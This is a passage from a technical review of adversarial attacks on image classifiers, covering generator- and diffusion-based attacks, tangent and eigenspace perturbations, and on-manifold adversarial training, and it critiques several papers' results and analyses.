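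The generator's images differ from real photographs. The same ResNet-50, trained only on generated images, was 7.5 percentage points less accurate on the original test photographs (67.21 per cent) than on their generated versions. Some labels may also be wrong, because the search for w does not use the label and could lose the object that gave the photograph its class. This might partly explain why accuracy was only about 75 per cent with ten broad classes, although the classifier also trained for no more than 20 passes through the data. Because one StyleGAN generates all ten classes, an attack could also change an image's true class, and only the small limit on the latent perturbation discourages this.

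### Diffusion-based attacks

A diffusion model has no short latent code, but an attacker can use a partly noised version of the image instead. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack as the first attack to use a diffusion model. DiffAttack runs the model backwards to get the noisy version, then changes it to raise the classifier's loss on the image the model generates from it. One further term in the objective disrupts the model's match between image and text, and another preserves the image's structure. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes several variants, including Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image during the gradient search, and StealthDiffusion, which adds a module that keeps the result consistent with the original.

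Other attacks generate a new image from random noise instead of starting from a photograph. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) build on a method that adds the classifier's gradient to each denoising step. They observe that this earlier method often produces almost the same image the model would have generated without the gradient, plus a faint adversarial pattern. An attack can therefore use a generative model throughout and still find much the same kind of error as ordinary PGD.

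NatADiff tries to avoid these faint patterns. For a chosen true class and target class, it repeats the following at each denoising step, although it uses the classifier only in part of the process:

1. Estimate the final clean image from the current noisy one.
2. Apply several transformations, such as crops and rotations, and average the classifier's raw scores over the transformed copies.
3. Compute the gradient that raises the target class's probability, and scale it to a fixed length.
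4. Combine this gradient with guidance from two text prompts, one that names the true class and one that names both classes.
5. Take a denoising step. At some stages, add noise again and repeat the step to correct errors.

If the classifier does not give the finished image the target label, NatADiff strengthens the guidance and tries again. Averaging over transformations should help because faint adversarial patterns rarely survive cropping or rotation. Peng and colleagues found that similar averaging aligns a gradient more closely with the tangent space. Each image takes about 103 seconds on one GPU.

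The next table shows the share of images that classifiers got wrong when the attacker used a ResNet-50's gradients. The last column averages the published rates for eight other classifiers. "Similar target" means the attacker targeted the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true class. ACA is an earlier diffusion-based attack that alters the content of a photograph.

| Attack | Starts from | Errors by ResNet-50 | Errors by eight others |
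|---|---|---|---|
| None | photograph | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Pixel PGD | photograph | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| DiffAttack | photograph | 92.5% | 41.6% |
| ACA | photograph | 78.8% | 49.6% |
| Classifier gradient only, random target | noise | 99.6% | 31.4% |
| Classifier gradient only, similar target | noise | 99.9% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, random target | noise | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, similar target | noise | 99.3% | 64.3% |

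Pixel PGD fools the ResNet-50 almost every time but hardly affects the other classifiers. NatADiff transfers much better, though its rates may be inflated. When the attack used only classifier gradients and random targets, the other classifiers' error rates were between 26 and 40 per cent, whichever of three quite different networks supplied the gradients. If the attack caused most of these errors, the rates would probably depend more on the source network. More likely, classifiers disagree with the intended label of many Stable Diffusion images even without an attack. If so, the 5.7 per cent error rate on photographs is the wrong baseline for attacks that start from noise.

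The prompt that names both classes is also a problem, because an image generated from "banana and burger" may contain both foods, in which case "banana" is not clearly a mistake. Collins and colleagues intend the true class to remain recognisable to a person, but one cannot tell from misclassification rates alone whether it does. They acknowledge that visible artefacts inflated the success rate of random-target attacks on ViT-H, a large transformer.

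### Differences from a tangent-constrained attack

An attack through a generative model accounts for the manifold's curvature at every step. In the earlier example of the unit circle with the loss 10x₁ + x₂, latent PGD with small steps would stop near an angle of 0.1, where the loss on the circle peaks. A tangent-constrained attack without a return step would continue until it reached its pixel limit.

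| | Tangent-constrained attack | Generative-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Straight directions from one point, unless the attacker recomputes them | Follows the decoder's curved surface |
| Usual limit | Distance in pixel space | Distance in latent space, or none |
| Starting image | The original image | Usually a reconstruction, or a new image |
| Effect of a poor generator | Wrong or missing tangent directions | Unrealistic or missing images |
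| Protection of the true label | A short pixel distance | A generator for each class, a label input or a small latent limit |

Both attacks can inherit errors from a learned decoder, but a small limit on pixel changes restricts the effect of those errors. In a generative-model attack, the generator produces the whole image. If it cannot produce birds seen from behind, the attack cannot find the classifier's errors on them. If it produces shapes halfway between a 5 and a 6, the attacker may count a reasonable classification as an error. A conditional generator helps only if it has learned the boundaries between classes correctly.

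An attacker can avoid some of the reconstruction error by adding only the difference D(z + η) − D(z) to the original image, which keeps details that the decoder cannot reproduce. The perturbed image then no longer lies exactly on the generator's surface. For small η, the difference is approximately Jη, so the method becomes an attack constrained to the tangent space at the reconstruction. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a residual-based method of this general kind for classifiers that reveal only their final label. It reports far fewer reconstruction flaws than an earlier attack through a GAN, and a search space of up to 2k dimensions instead of k.

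## Comparing the directions of tangent and generative-model attacks

A tangent-constrained attack with an l2 limit on the pixels moves an image along Pg, while a gradient step on a generator's latent code moves it along JJᵀg. If P and J come from the same decoder, both directions lie in the same tangent space, but the angle between them can still be large. Xiao and colleagues compared a flat attack with a generative-model attack on real images and concluded that the two attacks have similar directions. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that both attacks move images mostly within the same large subspace.

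### The eigenspace attack

The flat attack starts from an unknown function p that turns a latent code z into a real image. Instead of approximating p with a generative model, the attacker keeps only its first-order term, which allows perturbations of the form Jη, where J is now the Jacobian of p. But the attacker doesn't know J either. Xiao and colleagues therefore take all the training images with label y, compute their covariance matrix and use its leading eigenvectors in place of the columns of J. These eigenvectors are the principal components of the class. Each has an eigenvalue λ, the variance of the class's images in that direction. If the columns of U are the q leading eigenvectors, the attack solves

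maximise L(x + Uw, y), subject to ‖w‖ ≤ ε.

J depends on z, so each image has its own tangent space. U is the same for every image in the class, so the eigenspace attack uses one flat subspace per class. This subspace matches the tangent space everywhere only if the class manifold is flat. For example, suppose a class consists of points spread evenly over the quarter of the unit circle centred on (1, 0). Their variance is about 0.18 vertically and 0.008 horizontally, so the first principal component is vertical. This is the tangent direction at (1, 0), but the tangent at either end of the arc is 45 degrees from vertical.

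The eigenspace can also have far more dimensions than the tangent space. The bright spot on a ring, from the first section, has one tangent direction at each image. If the spot visits 20 positions that do not overlap, the 20 images are perpendicular to one another and have equal length, so 19 principal components share the variance equally. An eigenspace attack using all 19 could dim the spot and add a faint second one on the far side of the ring, which no small movement of the spot would do. An eigenspace attack on photographs of birds could add a faint image of one bird to a photograph of another.

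Despite this, the eigenspace attack has practical advantages. It needs no trained generator, and it starts from the original image instead of a reconstruction. It also allows a control, in which the attacker runs the same procedure on the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, using the same number of dimensions and the same l2 limit. Xiao and colleagues call the attack on the top components on-manifold and the one on the bottom components off-manifold. In practice these labels mean high variance and low variance, as they also do in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*.

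### Attack rates on CIFAR-10

The first test used a Wide-ResNet-28, a deep convolutional network, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. The network classified 92.14 per cent of the unperturbed test images correctly. The table gives its accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Permitted directions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top 500 components | 12% |
| Bottom 500 components | 22% |
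| All 3,072 | 5.27% |

With 500 dimensions, the attack on the top components was ten percentage points stronger. As Xiao and colleagues enlarged the subspaces to as many as 3,000 dimensions, accuracy approached that under unrestricted PGD. The two versions of the attack had to converge, because any two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of this pixel space share at least 2,928 dimensions. Results for an ordinary network on CIFAR-100 were similar.

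A random subspace of 500 dimensions would have been a useful third case. Without it, we can't tell whether the top components are more damaging than average or the bottom ones are less damaging. The 2,072 components in between could be more damaging than either group.

The advantage of the top components may also come more from their smoothness than from their relation to the manifold. The top principal components of photographs are mostly broad patterns of light and colour, and the last ones are fine patterns that alternate between neighbouring pixels. A convolutional network could respond more strongly to the broad patterns whether or not they keep an image on the manifold.

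The results for an adversarially trained network are harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74 and 66.43 per cent against attacks with 1,000 dimensions. They label these figures "bottom and top", which would make the off-manifold attack the stronger one, but they conclude the opposite in the surrounding text. The labels are probably in the wrong order, because earlier in the same sentence they refer to the "first or last" eigenvectors.

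Other work makes this reading more plausible. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* cites an earlier finding that training for robustness aligns a network's gradients with a small set of principal variations in the data. If those are the leading components, more of a robust network's gradient lies along them, so an attack along them should be stronger than one along the bottom components.

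Both figures are also lower than the same network's 73.22 per cent accuracy against unrestricted PGD. Unrestricted PGD can use every perturbation available to the restricted attacks, so with the same size limit and an equally good search it should lower accuracy at least as much. The attacks probably used different limits. The paper specifies an l2 limit of 0.5 for adversarial training, but no separate limit for the eigenspace attack.

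The clean accuracies also look wrong. The adversarially trained network has the higher one, 95.71 per cent, although adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-100, from 80.34 to 67.18 per cent. All these figures come from the 2022 preprint. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a later journal version in *Pattern Recognition, Volume 159* (2025), which may correct them. Unless it does, the results for the ordinary network are the better evidence.

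### What the direction comparison measured

To find which directions generative-model attacks use, Xiao and colleagues computed the principal components of the training images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and expressed the results of the generative attack in terms of these components. They averaged each component's coefficient over all the images and plotted the absolute values of the averages, which were largest for the top components. Since the eigenspace attack also moves images along the top components, they concluded that the two attacks have similar directions.

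A generator trained on real images would produce this pattern under almost any change to its latent code, because its outputs, like real images, differ from one another mostly along the top components. The plots would be evidence about the attack only if random latent changes gave a different pattern.

Averaging also cancels movements in opposite directions. If the attack moves half the images by +1 along one component and the other half by −1, the average is zero, so a component along which every image moved by only +0.1 would look more important. Taking absolute values before averaging would have avoided this.

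It is also unclear whether the plots show an average of adversarial examples, as described in the text, or an average of attack directions, as described in the caption. An average of adversarial examples is mostly the average image, plus a small perturbation. If the components were computed from images without subtracting the mean, the first component points almost exactly along the average image, so the plot would peak at that component even without an attack.

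Even a flawless version of the plot would show only that the two attacks' perturbations lie mostly in the same subspace, and they could still point in very different directions. Two random directions within a 500-dimensional subspace typically have a cosine of about 0.045 in absolute value, which puts them about 87 degrees apart. One attack could darken the sky behind a bird while the other lightened its wing, and both perturbations would lie mostly along the top components.

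### Comparing the attacks image by image

A more direct test would run both attacks on the same image, against the same classifier. Let a be the perturbation from the eigenspace attack, and let b = D(z + η) − D(z) be the perturbation from the generative attack. Subtracting D(z) instead of the original image keeps the reconstruction gap out of b. The cosine

a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

is 1 if the two perturbations point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The test would report the distribution of these cosines over many images.

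The measured cosines should be compared with those between random directions, which typically have size 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, in CIFAR-10's full pixel space and about 0.045 in a shared 500-dimensional subspace. A stricter baseline pairs the eigenspace perturbation of one image with the generative perturbation of another image from the same class. If the cosines are as large for mismatched pairs as for matched ones, the alignment comes from the class or the generator, not from the classifier's weaknesses at a particular image.

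Some agreement is automatic, because both attacks follow the same gradient. If they also share a tangent space, the dot product of their first-order directions is

Pg · JJᵀg = ‖Jᵀg‖²,

which is never negative. A positive average cosine would therefore mean little by itself.

Another test uses principal angles to compare the two sets of permitted directions without a classifier. Let the k columns of V be an orthonormal basis for the decoder's tangent space at one image, and let U be the eigenspace basis for the image's class. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same space, until the smaller space has no directions left. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀV. For example, a horizontal plane and a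 plane tilted by 45 degrees meet in a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 45 degrees.

When k is no larger than q, the average squared cosine is the share of the tangent space that lies in the eigenspace. For a random tangent space in n dimensions, this share averages q/n. On CIFAR-10, this average is 16 per cent with 500 components and 98 per cent with 3,000, so a large overlap with a large eigenspace is uninformative.

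The individual angles also need a baseline. According to random matrix theory, nearly all the principal angles between a random 128-dimensional subspace and a random 500-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10's pixel space are between about 54 and 78 degrees. An observed angle of 60 degrees would therefore not indicate a relationship, even though two random vectors in this space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

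Peng and colleagues' alignment score is already a per-image test of this kind for gradients. The same calculation could measure how much of a generative perturbation lies in the eigenspace. With 500 components on CIFAR-10, a random perturbation would score about 0.40.

### Two attacks in the same subspace

A linear model gives a prediction for the angle between the two attacks. Xiao and colleagues study two classes, labelled 1 and −1, whose images have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. Replacing x by −x in the second class turns the data into a single normal distribution with mean μ. The generator is the decoder of the linear VAE from the previous section:

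D(z) = Wz + μ, with W = U(Λ − σ²I)^½.

Λ is the diagonal matrix of the q largest variances λᵢ, and σ² is again the noise variance. The generator's output is flat, so its tangent space is the span of U at every point. Any difference between the attacks in this model comes from their limits, not curvature.

A latent change η moves the image by Wη in the generative attack, while coordinates w move it by Uw in the eigenspace attack. Each column of U has length 1, but column i of W has length √(λᵢ − σ²). A latent step of fixed length therefore moves the image farther in directions of high variance.

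The loss in this model is the negative log-likelihood of the image, which is ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant. Raising it makes the image less typical of its class. Let vᵢ be the coordinate of x − μ along component i. The gradient then has coordinates vᵢ/λᵢ. Substituting it into the two closed forms derived earlier gives the first-order movement along component i, up to a common factor for each attack:

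eigenspace attack: vᵢ/λᵢ

generative attack: (λᵢ − σ²)vᵢ/λᵢ, which is close to vᵢ when σ² is small.

For example, suppose there are two components, with variances 100 and 1, and no noise. An image one standard deviation from the mean along each component has v = (10, 1). The eigenspace attack moves it along (0.1, 1), and the generative attack moves it along (10, 1). These directions are about 79 degrees apart, although both attacks are restricted to the same plane.

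With q components and an image one standard deviation out along each, the cosine between the two directions is

q / √( Σλᵢ · Σ(1/λᵢ) ).

The cosine equals 1 only if all the variances are equal. If λᵢ is proportional to 1/i over 500 components, the cosine is 0.54. If λᵢ is proportional to 1/i², it is 0.06, barely above the 0.045 typical of random directions in the same subspace. In this model, the two attacks can therefore have almost unrelated directions even though their subspaces are identical.

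When the loss measures classification, the generative attack again puts a larger share of its movement along high-variance directions than the eigenspace attack does. The model's classifier uses the sign of μᵀΣ⁻¹x. To lower μᵀΣ⁻¹x for an image of class 1, the eigenspace attack moves along component i in proportion to −μᵢ/λᵢ, while the generative attack moves roughly in proportion to −μᵢ. A deep generator's singular values need not follow the class variances, so the angle between the two attacks on real images has to be measured.

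### Excess risk

Xiao and colleagues also calculate how much each attack raises the loss in this model. The excess risk is the average loss under the best perturbation minus the average loss without one. Instead of a fixed limit, the attacker pays a penalty of ½L‖η‖², so a larger L means a smaller perturbation. When the data lie exactly in the generator's q dimensions, the proof of their first theorem leads to

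excess risk = (q/2) [ (L/(L − 1))² − 1 ]

for the generative attack, with L greater than 1. Each of the q directions contributes the same amount, whatever its variance. When the data also vary outside these dimensions, the theorem adds terms for the change in the images caused by encoding and decoding them.

For the eigenspace attack, with its own penalty L₂, the corresponding formula is

excess risk = ½ Σ [ (1 + 1/(L₂λᵢ − 1))² − 1 ].

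The sum runs over the q permitted components, and L₂λᵢ must exceed 1 for each of them. The component with the smallest variance, λ_q, contributes most to the sum. The next table applies both formulas to the example with variances 100 and 1, using L = L₂ = 11. Typical movement is the root-mean-square distance in pixel space.

| | Variance 100 | Variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative: typical movement | 1.0 | 0.1 |
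| Generative: excess risk | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Eigenspace: typical movement | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Eigenspace: excess risk | 0.0009 | 0.105 |

The penalties measure different lengths, so the totals for the two attacks are not comparable. But the generative attack makes about 99 per cent of its squared movement along the high-variance direction, while the eigenspace attack makes about 99 per cent of its own along the lower-variance one.

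The first theorem gives an excess risk of order q/L² for the generative attack, and the second puts that of the eigenspace attack between the orders 1/(λ_qL₂)² and q/(λ_qL₂)². For small perturbations, the exact formulas give larger values. When L is large, (L/(L − 1))² − 1 is approximately 2/L, so the generative excess risk is about q/L. With q = 10 and L = 100, the exact value is 0.10, whereas q/L² is 0.001. The eigenspace excess risk is similarly about Σ 1/(L₂λᵢ), which lies between 1/(λ_qL₂) and q/(λ_qL₂). The upper bound in the second theorem is therefore too low for weak attacks, although the dependence on dimension and variance still holds.

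The generative result is easier to interpret in terms of the perturbation's size. The best perturbation pushes the latent code directly away from the origin, by a fraction 1/(L − 1) of its length. If ε is the root-mean-square length of this push, then

excess risk = ε√q + ½ε².

For a small push of a given latent length, a generator with four times as many latent numbers gives about twice the excess risk.

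Ordinary attacks correspond to the eigenspace attack with every component of pixel space included. If some components have zero variance, the excess risk is infinite. Xiao and colleagues conclude that ordinary attacks concentrate on off-manifold directions and tend to ignore on-manifold ones. They use the same model to explain the effects of adversarial training, which the next section covers. But the excess risk is infinite because of the choice of loss, negative log-likelihood, which is infinite for an image slightly off a noiseless flat manifold because the model assigns it zero density. A neural network's loss on the same image is finite and may hardly have changed.

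### Where the model and the experiment disagree

In the linear model, most of the eigenspace attack's excess risk comes from low-variance directions, so an attack on the bottom 500 components should be stronger than one on the top 500. The model fails to predict the main experimental result it accompanies, because the attack on the bottom 500 was weaker against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

The difference between likelihood and classification may explain part of this. The classifier's sensitivity to component i is μᵢ/λᵢ, which depends on the class means as well as the variances. If μᵢ falls faster than λᵢ from the top components to the bottom ones, perturbations along the top components are the most damaging. This could happen if the classes differ in broad patterns of colour and light but not in fine patterns.

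Incomplete training is another possible explanation, since the model assumes a classifier that has learned the true means and variances. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* points out that gradient descent converges slowly in low-variance directions, and argues that this can cause fragility. When the high-variance directions cannot separate the classes, a robust classifier needs features in the low-variance directions, which standard training may not have finished learning.

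In the extreme case, every training image has a value of zero in some direction. Each gradient update to a linear classifier's weights is a weighted sum of training images, so training never changes the weight in that direction unless it includes a further penalty. The sensitivity in that direction depends on the random starting weights. It may be large or small, but unlike in the linear model, it does not grow without limit as the variance approaches zero.

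### Why on-manifold attacks look strong in one study and weak in another

Shamir and colleagues found that a tangent-constrained attack on CIFAR-10 had to move images about six times as far as ordinary PGD, whereas Xiao and colleagues concluded that on-manifold attacks are more successful than off-manifold ones. These results appear to conflict mainly because the two comparisons use different numbers of dimensions. Shamir and colleagues compared 128 tangent directions with all 2,944 normal ones, while Xiao and colleagues' eigenspace experiment compared 500 directions with 500 others.

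Both patterns can occur in a single classifier. Suppose the classifier is locally linear, and each of the top 500 components contributes twice as much to the squared length of the gradient g as each of the other 2,572. An attack within a subspace must move the image ‖g‖/‖Pg‖ times as far as an unrestricted attack, where P projects onto that subspace. The table also includes a 128-dimensional tangent space that lies inside the top 500 components.

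| Permitted directions | Dimensions | Distance relative to an unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Top components | 500 | 1.89 |
| Bottom components | 500 | 2.67 |
| Everything outside the top 500 | 2,572 | 1.18 |
| Tangent space | 128 | 3.74 |
| Normal space | 2,944 | 1.04 |

At equal dimension, the on-manifold attack is stronger, requiring a distance of 1.89 instead of 2.67. But the tangent-constrained attack is much weaker than the attack in the normal space, because the normal space has 23 times as many directions. For the same reason, an attack on everything outside the top 500 components is stronger than an attack on the top 500.

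The doubled contribution is only an illustration. Shamir and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 classifier was slightly less sensitive to a typical tangent direction than to a typical normal one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advantage of the top components over the bottom ones, because the components in the middle could raise the average. The networks and images also differed, and the autoencoder's tangent spaces were imprecise.

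The eigenspace, with 500 components, also has far more dimensions than the 13 to 26 that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10. Even if the true dimension were 100, most perturbations in the eigenspace would leave the manifold. An eigenspace attack can therefore be strong even if the tangent space is small and contains few damaging directions.

The studies also measure success differently. Shamir and colleagues report the distance an attack needs, while the eigenspace experiment reports accuracy at a fixed limit. Suppose ordinary PGD needs a distance of 0.1 for some image and the limit is 0.5. An attack that needs four times the distance still succeeds, so both attacks count as successes. The difference affects accuracy only when the limit is small enough for the weaker attack to fail.

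None of this conflicts with the finding of Stutz and colleagues that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, although on-manifold ones exist. An unrestricted attack looks for a small perturbation that causes an error, and nothing keeps that perturbation near the manifold, even when a larger one along the manifold would also cause an error. To compare the directions fairly, a researcher would have to attack the same images and classifier in the local tangent space, the class eigenspace and random subspaces of matching dimension, and record how far each attack must move an image to cause an error.

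## Training classifiers on tangent and on-manifold perturbations

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. For each training image, the attack looks for the permitted perturbation r that raises the loss most, and the network's weights then change to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Training therefore tries to

minimise the average over images of max L(x + r, y),

where the maximum runs over all permitted r. Permitting only tangent perturbations, or only images that a generator can produce, changes which variations the network learns to ignore. Much of the work on such training aims at better accuracy on ordinary images, with robustness as a secondary goal.

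### Penalising change along tangent directions

The idea that a classifier's output should change little along tangent directions is older than adversarial training. Tangent propagation, from the early 1990s, applied it to known transformations such as rotation. The Manifold Tangent Classifier, which Rifai and colleagues introduced in 2011, learns from the data instead. Shaham and colleagues describe its two stages. The first trains each layer as a contractive autoencoder, whose code responds mainly to changes along the manifold. The second trains the classifier with the loss

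L(x, y) + β Σ (u·∇o(x))²,

where o is the network's output, u runs over a basis of the tangent space and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the basis is orthonormal, the sum equals ‖P∇o‖².

Adversarial training within the tangent space has a similar effect. The strongest perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ε‖Pg‖, so training on it approximately minimises

L(x, y) + ε‖Pg‖.

The two penalties can differ considerably in strength, although Shaham and colleagues call them analogous. The Manifold Tangent Classifier uses the gradient of the output, while adversarial training uses the gradient of the loss. For a two-class network with score o, a positive correct label and the loss ln(1 + exp(−o)), the loss gradient g is ∇o divided by −(1 + exp(o)). At o = 5, g is about 150 times shorter than ∇o, so adversarial training with a small ε adds almost no penalty for an image that the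 network already classifies confidently, while the Manifold Tangent Classifier still penalises it in full.

Shaham and colleagues tested only ordinary norm limits, not the tangent version, with one attack step per image. This training still slightly raised accuracy on unperturbed images. With an l-infinity limit, accuracy rose from 99.09 to 99.33 per cent on MNIST and from 90.79 to 91.36 per cent on CIFAR-10. A small gain in ordinary accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a tangent restriction has helped.

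Random noise is a useful control because it can follow the manifold's geometry without being chosen to fool the classifier. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) compares ordinary Gaussian noise with three alternatives. Tangent noise is Gaussian noise projected onto the tangent space. Geodesic noise starts in the same direction as tangent noise and travels the same distance, but follows the curve of the manifold. Brownian noise takes many small random steps along the manifold.

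Suppose a network's output f already matches its targets and the loss is half the squared error. Tangent noise of standard deviation σ then adds, on average,

(σ²/2) ‖P∇f‖²

to the loss. Ordinary noise adds the same amount plus a matching penalty on the normal part of the gradient, so projecting the noise only removes a penalty. Under the same assumptions, an adversarial tangent perturbation of length ε adds ½ε²‖P∇f‖². Random tangent noise of that length adds only 1/k as much, where k is the number of tangent directions. With 16 directions, the noise would have to be four times as long to match the attack, and its curvature error would be about 16 times as large.

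Jacobsen and colleagues tested the methods on surfaces in three dimensions, including a rolled-up sheet and several spheroids and tori. On strongly curved surfaces, noise that took account of the geometry improved generalisation and made the results less sensitive to the choice of settings. On simpler surfaces it did at least as well as training without noise. Training can therefore gain some of the benefit of following the manifold without adversarial perturbations. But these surfaces have only one normal direction, so on average two thirds of the squared length of ordinary noise is tangent. For MNIST with 16 tangent directions, the share would be 2 per cent, and the types of noise could compare quite differently.

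### Separate tangent and normal penalties

Yu and colleagues, whose training images mostly lacked labels, started from virtual adversarial training, or VAT, which penalises the largest change in output that a small perturbation can cause. VAT treats all directions alike. Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization, or TNAR, splits the penalty in two:

loss on labelled images + α₁ R(tangent) + α₂ R(normal) + α₃ entropy.

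R(tangent) is the change in output under the strongest tangent perturbation, found by solving the eigenvalue problem described earlier. R(normal) is the same quantity for a perturbation approximately normal to the manifold. The entropy term encourages confident predictions.

The split lets Yu and colleagues set a different length limit for each kind of perturbation. They argue that a single limit works poorly for photographs because neighbours in pixel space often belong to different classes. For most of the 500 CIFAR-10 images they examined, the nearest image of another class was about as close as the nearest image of the same class, or closer.

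The table gives error rates in per cent without data augmentation, using tangent spaces from a variational autoencoder. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Method | FashionMNIST, 100 labels | FashionMNIST, 1,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 27.69 | 14.51 | 4.28 | 13.15 |
| Tangent penalty only | 26.45 | 14.02 | 5.62 | 13.87 |
| Normal penalty only | 27.83 | 15.44 | 4.05 | 15.91 |
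| Both (TNAR) | 23.35 | 12.86 | 3.80 | 12.06 |

With random shifts and similar augmentation, TNAR's error on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.85 per cent, against 10.55 for VAT.

The tangent penalty alone beat VAT only on FashionMNIST, and the normal penalty alone beat it only on SVHN. The improvement comes from using both, though some of it may come from having two adjustable limits instead of one. Yu and colleagues could have checked this by splitting pixel space into two random subspaces of the same dimensions. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, VAT also used an image preprocessing step that TNAR did not.

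An artificial example gives better evidence that the tangent directions themselves matter. Yu and colleagues placed 3,000 unlabelled points near two concentric circles, of radius 0.9 and 1.1, and added three labelled points on each. VAT's error rate was 23.80 per cent. TNAR's was 12.45 per cent with tangents from a rough autoencoder and 9.90 per cent with the exact tangents. Adding the entropy term to the version with exact tangents reduced the error to zero.

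On images, the variational autoencoder also worked better than the localized GAN, although the GAN produced more detailed images. Yu and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than detail, because more varied output provides more tangent directions for the attack to use. All these results measure errors on unperturbed images, so they don't show whether TNAR makes a classifier harder to attack.

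### On-manifold training and ordinary accuracy

Stutz and colleagues used their latent-space attack during training, so that the network learns from the hardest images a decoder can produce near each training image. They varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks at each size. On FONTS, where they had the exact decoder, this on-manifold training lowered the test error substantially, most of all with few training images. Most of this benefit remained with a learned decoder on FONTS. The gain was smaller but still significant on EMNIST, and largely disappeared on FashionMNIST and the celebrity photographs of CelebA, where the decoders were poorer.

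This pattern fits how the method works. A good decoder produces new, correctly labelled training images like those in the test set, while a poor one produces distorted images that use up some of the network's capacity.

Stutz and colleagues also avoided the problem by using known transformations. They trained on adversarially chosen shifts, shears, scalings and rotations, with the same six parameters as in FONTS. This restored the gain on both EMNIST and FashionMNIST, and it worked better than applying the same transformations at random. So searching for hard examples helped beyond adding variety, at least for these six parameters.

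Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy. On FONTS it needed about one and a half to two times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues argue that this is because ordinary adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold, which forces the network to learn noise patterns as well as the letters. Mixing the two kinds of adversarial example gave intermediate results, with higher accuracy but less robustness to ordinary attacks than ordinary adversarial training alone.

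### Training against one attack and testing with the other

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pixel PGD, latent PGD, or both, then tested every network against each attack, using the same attack limits as in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The ImageNet rows use the setting of Lin and colleagues.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
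| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| | Pixel PGD | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| | Latent PGD | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| | Both | 98.45 | 95.70 | 96.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| | Pixel PGD | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| | Latent PGD | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| | Both | 79.21 | 49.77 | 28.54 |
| ImageNet, ten groups | Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| | Pixel PGD | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
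| | Latent PGD | 78.10 | 0.03 | 27.53 |
| | Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Robustness to one attack hardly carried over to the other. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on pixel PGD kept 50.18 per cent accuracy against that attack but only 8.51 per cent against latent PGD. The network trained on latent PGD kept 26.66 per cent against latent PGD and 3.21 per cent against pixel PGD, slightly below the accuracy of a network with no adversarial training.

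On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training on both attacks gave roughly the same accuracy against each attack as training on that attack alone. On the ImageNet groups, accuracy against latent PGD was seven percentage points lower than with training on latent PGD alone. These figures overstate the protection against an attacker who can choose the better attack for each image. Against such an attacker, the jointly trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy is at most 28.54 per cent, and could be much lower if the two attacks fool different images. The tests also do not cover perturbations that are part latent and part pixel, the kind that required the fourth term in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*.

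The results in the column without an attack are consistent with the findings of Stutz and colleagues about decoder quality. Latent training lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where the VAE produced blurred images. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the ImageNet groups, where the generator could produce every training image exactly.

Lin and colleagues call the joint method Dual Manifold Adversarial Training. They also tested it against attacks that neither kind of training had used. Against l2 perturbations and artificial fog, the jointly trained network was about 10 per cent more accurate than one trained only on pixel attacks. They saw similar improvements on the original photographs, which do not lie exactly on the generator's surface.

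### On-manifold robustness and generalisation

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation. An image on the manifold could turn up in the test set, so a classifier that gets it wrong has made an ordinary generalisation error. As they added training images, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together closely on FONTS and EMNIST. The relationship was looser on FashionMNIST, which they attribute to the decoder. The success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed with test error unless the network had been adversarially trained.

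The argument holds for each individual error but not for the attack's success rate. Test error measures how much of the manifold the classifier gets wrong, whereas the success rate measures how much of the manifold lies near an error, which depends on how the errors are spread out.

Suppose a class manifold is a line of length 100, and the classifier errs on ten separate stretches of length 0.01. Its test error is 0.1 per cent, but an attacker who can move a distance of 1 in either direction can reach an error from 20.1 per cent of the line. A second classifier with all its errors in one stretch of length 0.1 has the same test error, but the attack succeeds from only 2.1 per cent of the line. With more dimensions, the gap between test error and attack success can be far greater, as it was for the sphere classifier of Gilmer and colleagues.

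The MNIST results of Xiao and colleagues show the same thing in a real network. Ordinary and latent training gave almost equal accuracy on the test set, 98.82 and 98.63 per cent. But latent PGD reduced accuracy to 10.74 per cent after ordinary training and only to 96.78 per cent after latent training.

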